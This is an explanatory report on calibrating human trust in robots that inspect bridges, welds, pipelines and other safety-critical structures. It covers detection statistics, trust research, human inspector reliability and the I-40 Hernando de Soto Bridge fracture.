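# Calibrating human trust in robots that inspect safety-critical structures

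## Inspection robots and the meaning of trust in them

A structural inspection is an examination of a bridge, ship hull, pressure vessel, pipeline, railway track or similar structure to find damage before it leads to failure. Inspectors look for cracks, corrosion that has thinned the metal, and deformation such as a dent or a sagging beam. The owner, an engineer or a regulator then decides whether to repair the structure, keep it in use or close it. A missed crack can grow until the part breaks, and a false report of a crack can send a crew to dig up a sound pipe.

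Much of this work relies on non-destructive testing, which examines a material without harming it. In ultrasonic testing, for example, a probe sends a pulse of sound into steel and times the echo from the far wall or from a flaw, which gives the remaining thickness or the depth of the flaw. Robots carry such instruments to places that are slow, dangerous or impossible for people to reach. *Your Full Guide to Robotic Infrastructure Inspection* (Singh, 2026) lists cameras, depth sensors and ultrasonic probes among the equipment on robots that inspect bridges, tunnels, pipelines and offshore platforms.

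Inspection robots differ mainly in how they reach the surface they inspect. Drones photograph the undersides of bridges and the walls of tanks. Crawlers drive over hulls and storage tanks, often on magnetic wheels, and press a probe against the plate. Underwater vehicles film and measure piles, hulls and pipelines. In-pipe tools travel through pipelines. Automated scanners move a probe over a weld or tube on a fixed path, so each reading has a known position.

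Speed is a large part of the appeal of inspection robots. Zhao (2020), in *Robotic Non-Destructive Testing of Manmade Structures*, describes BETOSCAN, a robot that German engineers presented in 2009. It drives over the concrete decks of parking garages and measures the risk of corrosion in the steel inside. Surveys with hand-held electrodes were so slow and expensive that owners often paid only for a partial one, whereas the robot could map a whole garage in a day. The engineer who receives such a map usually hasn't examined the deck in person and has to judge how much to rely on the map.

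### Four things a person may trust a robot for

That judgement covers at least four separate matters: whether the robot moves safely, whether it inspects the whole area, whether it measures correctly, and whether the interpretation is right. This is a working division for the cases that follow and does not come from the trust literature.

Safe movement is the easiest of these to observe. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the power industry, invited four vendors to try their robots at its Lenox site for a week, according to its *Research & Technical Content* page. The trials included obstacle avoidance, night work and staged defects. A robot can avoid obstacles well and still miss a defect. EPRI also planned to separately evaluate the sensor package on the back of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, including the predictions of its AI software.

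Coverage is harder to check from a report, because a sound surface and a surface the robot never reached both produce no finding. At the Hanford Site, a former plutonium complex in Washington state, cameras on push rods could travel only about 10 feet at a time in waste pipes that run for hundreds of feet. MarineLink's *Crawling to the Rescue* describes the replacement, a two-by-six-inch crawler from Sandia National Laboratories that can drive around 90-degree bends. On underwater bridge piles, divers used to clean and inspect only a narrow strip on a sample of piles, according to 24 Kanal's *Цей унікальний підводний робот замінить людей на одній із найнебезпечніших робіт*, a Ukrainian news report on an Australian robot called SPIR. The robot grips the pile, blasts off marine growth up to 20 cm thick, photographs the cleaned surface and builds a three-dimensional map with positions. The map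 should show engineers which parts the robot did not reach.

Correct measurement depends on both the sensor and how it is positioned relative to the surface. Zhao notes that a robot scanning for surface defects needs the material in a very precise orientation to the scanner. A probe at the wrong angle can return a clean-looking signal from a cracked weld.

People can misinterpret a correct measurement. In a National Grid project on substations, a walking robot carried an instrument that locates partial discharge, a small electrical discharge inside damaged insulation that engineers treat as an early sign of equipment failure. According to the project page of the Energy Networks Association, the trade body for British grid companies, the robot's legs pick up a small charge when they lift off the ground under live conductors and release it when the feet come down. The locator is sensitive enough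 to detect this discharge. A technician who took the reading as proof of a fault would have looked for damage in sound equipment. Similarly, a sensor may correctly measure a transformer's vibration when the cause is a road crew outside the fence.

The robot and the software that interprets its images may also come from different companies. UK Power Networks' *Automated tunnel and shaft inspections* describes trials in tunnels near Leicester Square in London, where Spot carries the cameras and a web platform from the engineering firm Arup uses machine learning to mark areas of degradation in the images. Seeing the robot walk reliably gives users no evidence of how well the platform identifies degradation.

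### Probability of detection and false calls

Probability of detection, one of two figures engineers use to express the quality of an inspection, is the chance that the inspection finds a flaw of a given size when the flaw is there. If a laboratory prepares test plates with 50 cracks, each 3 mm deep, and a scanner finds 40 of them, its probability of detection for 3 mm cracks in such plates is 80%. The figure would normally be lower for 1 mm cracks, and could be lower for 3 mm cracks under rust.

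A false call is a report of a flaw where there is none. If the same scanner passes over 200 sound sections and reports a flaw in 6 of them, its false call rate is 3%. A more sensitive setting usually finds more cracks but also produces more false calls.

How much a single result should be believed also depends on how common flaws are in the structure. If 10 of 1,000 weld sections are cracked, a scanner with a 90% probability of detection and a 3% false call rate finds 9 of the cracks and raises about 30 false calls among the 990 sound sections. Only 9 of the roughly 39 reported flaws, or 23%, are real. Of the roughly 961 sections that pass as clean, only one has a crack. An inspector therefore has good reason to doubt this scanner's alarms but accept its clean results, provided that the owner can tolerate one missed crack.

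If 200 of the 1,000 sections are cracked, the same scanner finds 180 of them and raises 24 false calls. This means 88% of its reported flaws are real, but 20 of the 796 sections it passes as clean are cracked. Inspectors have more reason to trust its alarms than before and less reason to trust its clean results, even though the scanner has not changed.

### Levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of a task it does without human decision or control. A single rating for the whole robot hides differences between types of task. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating automation separately for four types: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

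Autonomy ratings for inspection robots can differ widely. An operator steers Sandia's pipe crawler with an ordinary video game controller, so the crawler has low autonomy even in acquiring information. SPIR finds its own way around the pile, recognises the type and thickness of the growth and plans its cleaning path without an operator. It has high autonomy in acquiring information and in one physical action, cleaning, while engineers on the boat use its map to assess the pile. Okaz's *«هيئة الطرق» تطلق روبوتاً لفحص العبّارات الأنبوبية* describes a culvert robot of the Saudi roads authority. The robot's built-in software detects cracks, deformation and blockages in the video and writes detailed reports, so the analysis is largely automatic, and the authority presents the reports as support for its own decisions.

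The distinction matters for trust because the person checks something different in each type of task. An engineer looking at SPIR's photographs can still notice a crack on their own. Someone reading an automatic report sees the conclusion first and may accept it without looking at the video, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

### What trust is and how it forms

John Lee and Katrina See, in their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a robot, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, call this the most widely adopted definition. Vulnerability is essential to it because a person with nothing to lose does not need to trust. The engineer who signs off a pressure vessel and the people who work beside it all have a great deal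 to lose.

Reliance is depending on the system, for example by accepting its result without checking. Trustworthiness is how well the machine performs a given task in given conditions. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, so low trust in a machine that performs badly is calibrated. Overtrust is trust higher than the machine's performance warrants, and mistrust is trust lower than the evidence supports.

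Lee and See held that trust rests on three kinds of knowledge about a system. Performance is what the system does and how well, such as a scanner's record on test plates. Process is how it works. An inspector who knows that ultrasound hardly crosses an air gap will understand why a reading over loose coating means little. Purpose is why its makers built it. A crawler built to measure wall thickness may do that very well but be the wrong tool for finding fine cracks. Trust based only on a good record is fragile, because the record doesn't show the conditions under which it stops applying.

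In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir described trust in automation as having three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before any contact with the machine and varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust varies with workload, weather, light and the person's confidence in their own skill. Learned trust grows from knowledge of the system and experience with it. A Boston Dynamics customer story about a National Grid converter station illustrates the situational layer. Operators there can run Spot from a control room where they already watch 20 other screens, so they probably have less attention to spare for a doubtful image than an operator who walks behind the robot.

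Walker and colleagues find the border between situational and learned trust unclear and propose a simpler account, which they developed for cars. Before first using a system, a person draws on manuals, media and other people to form a mental model, a working idea of what the system does and where it fails. This model sets the person's initial trust, which influences how much they rely on the system in a given situation. They then watch what happens, judge whether their reliance was appropriate and adjust the model.

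They illustrate the cycle with an on-road study by Matthias Beggiato and colleagues. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable from the fifth. Limitations they had read about but never met on the road tended to disappear from their mental models. Walker and colleagues therefore want to measure experience by the range of situations a person has met with a system, rather than by hours or distance. By that standard, an inspector who has used a crawler on a hundred clean, flat plates is still a beginner on pitted or curved ones.

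The best-known meta-analysis of trust in robots, by Peter Hancock and colleagues in 2011, pooled the results of many studies and sorted the influences on trust into those of the robot, the task and environment, and the human. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) reports that the robot's characteristics had the largest effect in that analysis, followed by the task and then the human. A 2007 meta-analysis of diagnostic aids by Wickens and Stephen Dixon also suggests that the machine's performance matters, since aids less than about 70% reliable were worse than no aid at all.

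These rankings are averages over many kinds of machine and experiment, and they do not show which factors matter once a machine is reliable enough for safety-critical work. Rezaei Khavas lists a person's understanding of the system among the human factors, the group with the least weight. A field study on British railways found that understanding mattered much more.

### Understanding in a real control room

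Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied signallers who work with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a system that had run parts of the UK rail network for decades. ARS sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when trains run late. It does not show in advance which route it will set. Signallers watch it and can switch it off, block it on one stretch of track, or set a route before it does.

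The researchers observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes at four signalling centres. Every five seconds, an observer coded what the signaller was doing. Afterwards each man rated 19 statements about ARS, including "I trust ARS", on a five-point scale.

The signallers spent an average of 9% of the time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1% to 19%, even though traffic at each workstation was nearly the same in every session. The researchers compared the eight men who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, and gave higher ratings for feedback and overall trust. The groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence.

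Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They studied only thirteen people and compared 19 statements across three activities (monitoring, intervening and time away from signalling). About three of these 57 tests would be statistically significant by chance, and nine were. A more basic difficulty is that every signaller worked with the same system, so its actual reliability could hardly explain why some intervened more than others. In laboratory experiments that deliberately vary reliability, the effect is large. Both results can be true, because a machine's performance may set the general level of trust in it, while understanding accounts for differences among the people who use it.

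The answers also suggest that trust can depend on conditions. All the signallers agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. Balfe and colleagues think that signallers may learn in which situations to trust the system and take over in the others. An inspection team could do the same with a robot that is dependable on bare steel and poor on rust, but only if someone has told them, or they have seen for themselves, which surfaces it inspects reliably.

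### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers can observe and count reliance because it is behaviour, but they cannot directly observe trust, which is an attitude. People's trust in a system often does not match their reliance on it. Signallers' ratings of overall trust in ARS were neutral, three strongly disagreed that they trusted it, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Yet they left it running in 23 of the 24 sessions. Balfe and colleagues also describe experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators turned to an unreliable automatic controller during faults because they could no longer control the plant manually.

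Researchers usually measure trust as an attitude with questionnaires. These are easy to use and ask the person directly, but Rezaei Khavas points out that participants may give the answers they think the experimenter wants, and that people report more trust in a hypothetical setting than they show when they face a real risk. Most studies also ask only once, at the end, although trust changes during use. The questions vary a good deal between studies. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviews 34 articles on trust between people and robots. Ten gave no definition of trust and six used Lee and See's. Nine relied on questions the researchers had made up, and seven used a validated scale. One of the made-up questions was "Overall, how much would you trust an automated system?", which would be hard to answer for an inspector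 who trusts a drone to fly but doubts its crack detection.

Behavioural measures of trust avoid the problems of self-report. Researchers may count how often a person takes over from the robot, or how many of its results the person accepts without checking. But they must then decide which acts indicate trust, which is often difficult in inspection. A code may require a second reading of every weld regardless of what the inspector thinks of the scanner, and a short shutdown may leave no time for a second reading the inspector wanted. Researchers who counted only re-checks would classify the first inspector as distrustful and the second as trusting, and could be wrong about both. The simplest way to find out is to ask the inspectors as well.

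## How justified low trust differs from mistrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a machine can do, so calibrated trust can be low or high. Walker and colleagues give the example of a driver who gets ready to take the wheel because they expect the car to hand back control, which shows good calibration, whereas distrusting a car that drives safely and obeys the law does not. They still come across researchers who aim for as much trust as possible, whatever the technology.

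An observer can easily confuse mistrust with low trust that the evidence supports, because both lead someone to recheck a weld that the robot has passed. Whether the recheck is sensible depends on how often the robot misses cracks in such welds and how serious a missed crack would be.

### The same recheck on two kinds of weld

In an invented example, a robot scans 1,000 bare welds, 10 of which are cracked. Its probability of detection is 90%, so it finds 9 of the cracked welds. It also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, so it flags about 58 welds in total and clears about 940, one of which is cracked. The robot then scans 1,000 coated welds, 10 of which are also cracked. It still wrongly flags 5% of the sound welds but finds only 40% of the cracked ones, so 6 of the welds it clears are cracked.

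Suppose that a missed crack costs as much as 500 manual checks and that a manual check finds every crack. If 1 in 158 clear results on coated welds misses a crack, accepting one has an expected cost of 500 ÷ 158, or 3.2 manual checks. A recheck costs only one, so it is worth doing. If the rate on bare welds is 1 in 940, the expected cost is 500 ÷ 940, or 0.53 checks, so a recheck costs almost twice what it saves.

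| | Bare welds | Coated welds |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found, of 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Flagged welds that are cracked | 15% | 7% |
| Cleared welds that are cracked | 1 in 940 | 1 in 158 |
| Expected loss from accepting a clear result | 0.53 checks | 3.2 checks |
| Cost of a recheck | 1 check | 1 check |

An inspector who doubts the robot's reports of no crack is therefore well calibrated on the coated welds. The same doubt about the bare welds is mistrust, and acting on it would take 940 checks to find one crack, when finding one is worth 500 checks.

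Most of the welds the robot flags are sound in both conditions, but an inspector who ignored the flags for that reason would be making a serious mistake. A flagged bare weld is about 145 times as likely to be cracked as a cleared one, and checking it avoids an average loss equivalent to 77 checks.

These conclusions depend on the assumptions. With the costs above, rechecking cleared welds becomes worthwhile once the probability of detection falls below about 81%. If a manual check found only half of the remaining cracks, it would still save the cost of 1.6 checks per coated weld. The cost of a miss matters more. If a missed crack cost as much as 5,000 checks, as it might on a vessel that people work beside, rechecking would be worthwhile on the bare welds too. An inspector could then know that only 1 clear result in 940 is wrong, trust the robot as much as it deserves, and still check every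 weld, so rechecking alone does not prove mistrust.

### Conflicting words

Researchers have no settled word for trust that is too low. Lee and See called it "distrust", as Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) note in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*. Walker and colleagues also call it "distrust", but they use "mistrust" to mean overtrust. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, use "mistrust" for what happens when a badly calibrated mental model leads someone to misuse a system. Perkins, Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, use it for low trust with causes such as anger or distraction. A report that "operators showed mistrust of the crawler" could therefore mean that they relied on it too much or too little. Mistrust as defined earlier in this report covers only relying on it too little.

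Other authors use "distrust" for an attitude that may be justified. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define it as believing that a system cannot keep a particular "contract" and refusing to depend on the system to do so. A contract here is whatever the person expects the system to do, such as finding cracks in coated welds. Distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it.

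That definition requires more than a match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy the system is. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of trust questionnaires, equates warranted trust with calibrated trust, but the two can differ. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an attractive interface and an accurate model often come from the same large budget. A user who trusts the system because of its interface may happen to trust it the right amount, but that trust would not fall if the model got worse. Similarly, an inspector who dislikes all robots will be right to distrust one on the coated welds only by luck, and wrong to distrust it on the bare ones. Judging whether low trust is justified therefore requires knowing the reasons for it as well as its level.

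### Three tests

To separate well-calibrated low trust from mistrust, it helps to ask whether the person can cite evidence for their low trust, whether their trust varies by task and condition, and whether it changes with new results. Jacovi and colleagues' definitions support all three questions, but together the questions are a working tool that has not been validated as a scale.

Evidence can come from a system's record or from knowledge of how it works. A record counts only if the test cases resemble the ones the system will face, so results from forty bare test plates are weak evidence of how it will perform on coated welds. Jacovi and colleagues also accept as evidence the opinion of an expert who has examined the system, which matters on a site where most people have never seen the test data.

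The evidence for low trust also has to be strong enough. Inspectors may remember one bad miss for years, but a robot with a 90% probability of detection has a 65% chance of missing at least one crack in any ten, so one miss in ten is no reason to doubt the 90% figure. Missing three of five known cracks would be a reason to doubt it, because a robot with a 90% probability of detection would miss three or more less than 1% of the time, while one with a 40% probability would do so about 68% of the time.

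A person who can't cite evidence for their doubt is not necessarily mistrustful. People sometimes sense that something is abnormal before they can explain why, and some psychologists count this unease as a form of distrust. An experienced inspector who is uneasy about a clean signal has a reason to test that doubt by running the robot over a few known cracks.

Mistrust is harder to confuse with justified low trust when a system's capability varies. Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how closely changes in a person's trust follow changes in a system's capability. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that does no better than guessing on a two-way choice. If an explanation shows that the model is usually right on one recognisable type of case, a user can reasonably trust it there and nowhere else. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being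 able to tell the cases it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

In the weld example, an inspector does worse by trusting the robot equally on every weld. Across both batches, the robot finds 65% of the cracks, and about 1 in 270 cleared welds is cracked. An inspector who knew only these averages would recheck all 1,888 cleared welds and catch missed cracks worth 3,500 checks, for a net gain of about 1,610 checks. An inspector who rechecked only the coated welds would gain about 2,050. The first inspector's trust matches the robot's average reliability but not its reliability on any particular weld. Trust can also vary for the wrong reasons, for instance if an inspector doubts the robot on night shifts when only coatings affect its reliability.

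To test whether trust responds to new results, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring a person's trust, changing the system's actual ability, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted. Merritt and colleagues used a similar measure, which they called trust sensitivity, but warned that a very sensitive person may overreact. According to Lucas and colleagues, this can happen because people tend to expect machines to be perfect. A visible error can then push them from too much trust to too little, whereas small differences in reliability may go unnoticed. Trust therefore has to change by an amount that fits the results, as well as in the right direction.

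Suppose a new probe raises the robot's probability of detection on coated welds from 40% to 85%, and trials on enough coated test welds confirm it. Only about 1 in 630 cleared welds is now cracked, so rechecking is no longer worthwhile. If an inspector still believes that the robot misses most cracks and keeps rechecking at the old rate, low trust that was well calibrated before the new probe is now mistrust.

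Few studies can distinguish justified low trust from mistrust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. Most compared trust in a reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. This can show whether people notice the difference, but they may still trust both systems too much or both too little. Only 18 papers compared what people did with the best possible behaviour. In one of them, by Theodore Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could hand some images to an automated aid. The researchers knew how many images a person should hand over, so they could classify 18 participants as trusting the aid too much and 10 as trusting it too little. Wischnewski and colleagues warn that a participant may also hand over images simply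 to save effort. None of the 96 was a field study, and few recruited experts.

### Trust in purpose and process

The weld example concerns performance, which was also Lee and See's focus when they wrote about calibration. Lucas and colleagues argue that trust in a system's purpose and process can be well or badly calibrated too. Their example is a worker beside a factory robot. If the designers never gave the robot the goal of avoiding people, low trust in its purpose is calibrated, and a worker who assumes good intentions could get hurt. If the designers did have that goal but wrote vision and movement software that doesn't achieve it consistently, trust in the robot's purpose should be high and trust in its process low. A machine has no intentions of its own, so Lucas and colleagues treat it as an extension of its designers and of the employer who adopts it. They add that people tend to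 assume a good purpose from the start.

If a vendor tunes an inspection robot's crack detection software to produce few false calls because clients complained about needless excavations, the software will tend to miss more small cracks. An inspector who knows the alarm threshold and the reason for it has grounds to doubt a report of no cracks, even before the robot has missed anything. This is a reason to doubt the robot's results for small cracks, but not its map of wall thickness. A good record on large cracks should do little to change that doubt, but a new threshold, or one set by an independent engineer, should change it.

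Doubts about process are similar, except that the evidence comes from physics or software. Lucas and colleagues do not give a rule for combining the three grounds when they conflict, as when a method looks unsound but has a perfect record. A sensible approach is to rely on the record where the tests resembled the job ahead, and on knowledge of the process where they did not.

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, put more weight on purpose. They imagine a health insurer that sets premiums using software that scores people's risk of illness. Independent agencies have certified the software. They argue that a customer may still be justified in distrusting it even if its scores are accurate, partly because the company earns more when scores are too high. This conflicts with defining calibration by performance alone, which would make the customer's distrust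 mistrust. The conflict narrows if one separates believing that the scores are wrong from demanding to see how the company produces them. The insurer's incentive supports the demand but not the belief. A plant owner who loses production whenever a robot finds a flaw has a comparable incentive, and an inspector could reasonably ask for the raw signals or an independent sample.

Paaßen and colleagues also question whether the idea of trust suits everyone a system affects. They borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which is possible harm to those whose decisions lead to it, and danger, which is possible harm to those who merely face it. On this view, only people who take a risk can trust. An engineer who accepts a robot's report takes a risk, while people who live beside the pipeline face a danger and have neither the test results nor a choice about the robot. The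 three tests suit inspectors and engineers, but it would be unfair to call the neighbours mistrustful because they can't cite a probability of detection.

### Telling people to be sceptical

Telling people to stay sceptical, a simple remedy for trusting machines too much, did not help when Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested it in *Interacting with fallible AI*. Peters and Visser (2023) had earlier proposed, in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, that a healthy amount of distrust alongside trust would reduce both overtrust and disuse.

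The study included four experiments with 131 people, 61 in a laboratory and 70 online. In two, participants sorted geometric forms into two types according to rules they had to work out, and in the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday scenes were real or AI-generated. Everyone first classified 216 images alone. In a second session, they classified 216 with advice that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had constructed. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images, then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 before returning to 90% for the last 72.

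Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the AI generally did well and that they should use its classifications. They told the other group to use the advice too, but to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They also said that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a statistic that expresses how well a person tells two categories apart regardless of any leaning towards one answer. A value of 0 means guessing. Advice raised participants' average score from 0.95 to 1.83, with a gain of 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The warning failed because the sceptical group gained less from correct advice (1.4 against 1.5) and lost about as much from wrong advice (0.64 against 0.68). It accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group. The sceptical instruction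 produced better results in only one of the four experiments.

The most likely explanation is that the instruction told people to doubt without specifying which advice to doubt. Participants in both groups could already tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they accepted about 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong. The general warning did not improve that ability. Research on distrust as a state of mind, which Paaßen and colleagues review, found a similar trade-off: people in a distrustful state consider more alternatives and do better in unusual situations, but they also reject more correct information. An instruction to "be careful with the robot" would lead inspectors to recheck bare and coated welds alike, whereas "do not rely on clear results under coating" would lead them to recheck only where it is useful.

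Participants also rated their trust and distrust five times. Their trust did not change noticeably after the first drop in accuracy, from 90% to 75%. By the end of the bad phase, trust had fallen and distrust had risen, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. Performance did recover, with d′ at 2.0 both before and after the bad phase, and so did participants' ratings of how much they used the advice. The trust and distrust ratings therefore changed with new results during the decline but not during the recovery. That may be reasonable, since someone who has just watched a system fail has grounds to wait for more than 72 good images. But a researcher who had only the trust and distrust ratings would have expected participants to use the advice less, and they did not.

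The experiments are a limited guide to inspection. The participants were lay people who could lose at most a bonus, and a single question measured their trust. Peters and Scharlau did not check whether participants could recognise bad advice, and they suggest that expertise may be what makes distrust useful. The warning also came only before the task. They cite a study by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout did reduce over-reliance. A warning on the screen each time a crawler reaches a coated weld might therefore work better than a line in the training manual.

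### When a robot should leave low trust alone

Perkins and colleagues want the robot itself to correct people's trust. They compare the probability that the robot succeeds with the person's estimate of that probability. If the estimate is higher, the person overtrusts and the robot should dampen their trust, for example by warning that it is likely to make mistakes. If the estimate is lower, the robot should try to repair trust, for example by apologising. They make an exception, which they call respecting trust, when a person is angry, distracted or frustrated for reasons that have little to do with the robot's performance. The robot should then leave the person's trust as it is, because further messages would only add to their mental load.

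The robot would predict how much the person ought to trust it, given its successes, failures and the messages it has sent. If the person's trust stays below that prediction after the robot has tried to repair it, the robot would infer that something else is keeping trust low.

Perkins and colleagues have tested only part of this, in a small online game with ten rounds. A player and a simulated robot searched a building for targets that earned or lost points. After each round the player decided, without seeing the robot's latest results, whether to add them to the team's score. From the third round onwards, a robot that always gained points warned some players that it would identify targets badly, and the number who accepted its results fell from 23 to 13. A robot that always lost points apologised and promised to do better, and the number rose from 10 to 18. The effect wore off after about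 two rounds. Perkins and colleagues take this as evidence that such messages can shift trust in the intended direction. But both messages moved trust away from the robot's real performance, so the game also shows how a bad robot's messages could lead people to rely on it. Perkins and colleagues did not test whether leaving low trust alone helps anyone.

The low trust that the proposed method wants robots to respect is usually mistrust, because it comes from frustration rather than evidence. Respecting it means not arguing with the person at a bad moment. In inspection, a robot has a better reason to leave low trust alone, because the inspector may be right. An inspector who has seen the coating may know something that the robot's record omits, and would then be right to ignore the robot's reassurances, but the proposed method would treat that resistance as a sign of frustration.

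Comparing trust with a single reliability figure would cause a similar error on the welds. A robot that used only its average detection rate of 65% would classify an inspector's expectation of 40% on coated welds as too little trust and try to raise it. To avoid that, the robot would need separate detection rates for bare and coated welds, and information about which kind it was scanning.

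## Bridges: human inspectors as the standard of comparison

Bridge inspectors miss many cracks, so we can't assume, as in the weld examples above, that a manual check finds every one. This matters because owners usually judge a drone or crawler by whether it finds as much as a person would.

### How reliable bridge inspectors are

The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first comprehensive study of how well US bridge inspectors do their work, and it appeared 30 years after national inspection standards were introduced. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies completed ten tasks on seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania bridges stood on or over a stretch of turnpike that closed in 1968 and had received very little maintenance since.

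Six of the tasks were routine inspections, in which inspectors rate the deck, the structure that carries it and the supports on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Two were in-depth inspections, in which inspectors look closely for particular defects. In the other two, the inspectors followed their own state's procedures. Everyone had the same tools, and observers recorded what each inspector did.

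On average, the inspectors gave each part of a bridge four or five different ratings. From the spread, the researchers predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. A deck with an average rating of 5 ("fair") could therefore be rated anywhere from 3 ("serious") to 7 ("good"), depending on who inspects it.

According to the Federal Highway Administration, many in-depth inspections found nothing that a routine one would have missed, and only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identified crack indications. When 22 teams estimated how much of a concrete deck had delaminated (separated into layers internally), only six came within five percentage points of the correct figure.

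The 3.9% applies only to the cracks in the test bridges and is not a general probability of detection. The agency called for more research on which sizes of defect inspectors are likely to find. But the inspectors knew that observers were watching, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Ratings varied with the inspectors' eyesight, colour vision, training, fear of traffic and how rushed they were, as well as with light and wind. Inspectors who were comfortable on lifts and at heights tended to do better in the in-depth tasks, as did those who used a flashlight. Those who found small defects on one bridge also tended to find them on others, so there were large differences between individuals that the average does not show. An owner seldom knows how well its inspectors find defects, because US agencies set training and certification requirements but rarely test whether a person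 can find cracks in the field. Only two states reported testing their inspectors' eyesight.

Researchers still rely on these figures. *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (Jimenez Gil, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites them as evidence of how much inspectors differ.

Such an unreliable standard can make a good robot look bad. Suppose 100 welds are cracked and an inspector finds 4 of them, roughly the rate in the 2001 trials. A robot reports 60 of the cracked welds, including those 4. An owner who treats the inspector's report as the truth will count the other 56 as false alarms and conclude that 93% of the robot's alarms are wrong. That figure would seem to justify low trust in the robot, even though all its alarms were correct. A fair trial needs a better reference than a visual inspection, such as a second testing method or steel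 cut out and examined in a laboratory.

The same caution applies to condition ratings. If software rates a deck one point lower than an inspector did, the difference is no larger than the usual difference between two inspectors, and it does not show whether the software or the inspector is wrong.

### The Hernando de Soto Bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi River between Memphis, Tennessee, and West Memphis, Arkansas. On 11 May 2021, Michael Baker International inspectors examining its hanger cables noticed a fracture in a steel girder. The contractor called 911, and the authorities stopped traffic within hours (UALR Public Radio, *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge*, 2022). The bridge reopened on 2 August after $10 million in repairs, according to a presentation by the director of the Arkansas Department of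 Transportation (ARDOT) (Tudor, *National Roadshow Series*, 2022). Arkansas and Tennessee own the bridge jointly, and ARDOT carried out the annual inspections.

The fractured part was a tie girder, a hollow steel box that holds the two ends of an arch together as a string holds a bow. In *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021) traced the fracture to two repairs that the fabricator had made to a weld before the bridge opened in about 1973. Hydrogen had cracked both repairs, probably within hours. The cracks were about 17 cm and 20 cm long, and the deeper one went through 33 mm of a 35 mm plate. Both began on the inside face of the box, so they were not visible from outside.

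Ultrasonic testing should have found the two very large cracks. When Tennessee examined the bridge's welds with ultrasound in 1982, it recorded a flaw about 25 mm long in this same weld and classified it as slag, a trapped impurity, too minor to reject. Santosuosso and colleagues later cut the weld open at that spot and found a crack only 4 mm long. The 1982 inspection had therefore detected this tiny crack but missed both large ones nearby. Anyone who judged the inspection by the smallest flaw it found would have trusted it far too much.

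The large cracks later spread in stages. In the second stage, the fracture broke through the outer face of the girder and became visible. Santosuosso and colleagues think a kayaker photographed this fracture from the river in 2016 and a Michael Baker drone filmed it in May 2019. After 2019, the fracture ran through the rest of the side plate and into the top of the box. By the time the inspectors noticed it, the bridge's weight alone was stressing the remaining steel to about 80% of its yield strength.

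Michael Baker, whose drone had filmed the crack, commissioned the investigation, so its findings about the firm's conduct are not independent. However, ARDOT separately confirmed three days after the closure that the video showed damage in the same area.

### Why nobody acted on the footage

ARDOT's director, Lorie Tudor, said the five-hour drone video by the firm Michael Baker was meant only for assessing the bridge's rods and connectors, not the girder, according to the trade magazine ENR. She said the firm was not responsible and blamed ARDOT's normal inspections.

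Those inspections had missed the crack every year from 2016 to 2020. According to an Associated Press report in The Independent, one inspector missed it in four of those years, and another missed it in 2018, his first time inspecting that part of the bridge. ARDOT announced on 17 May 2021 that it had dismissed the first inspector because he "failed to carry out his responsibilities correctly".

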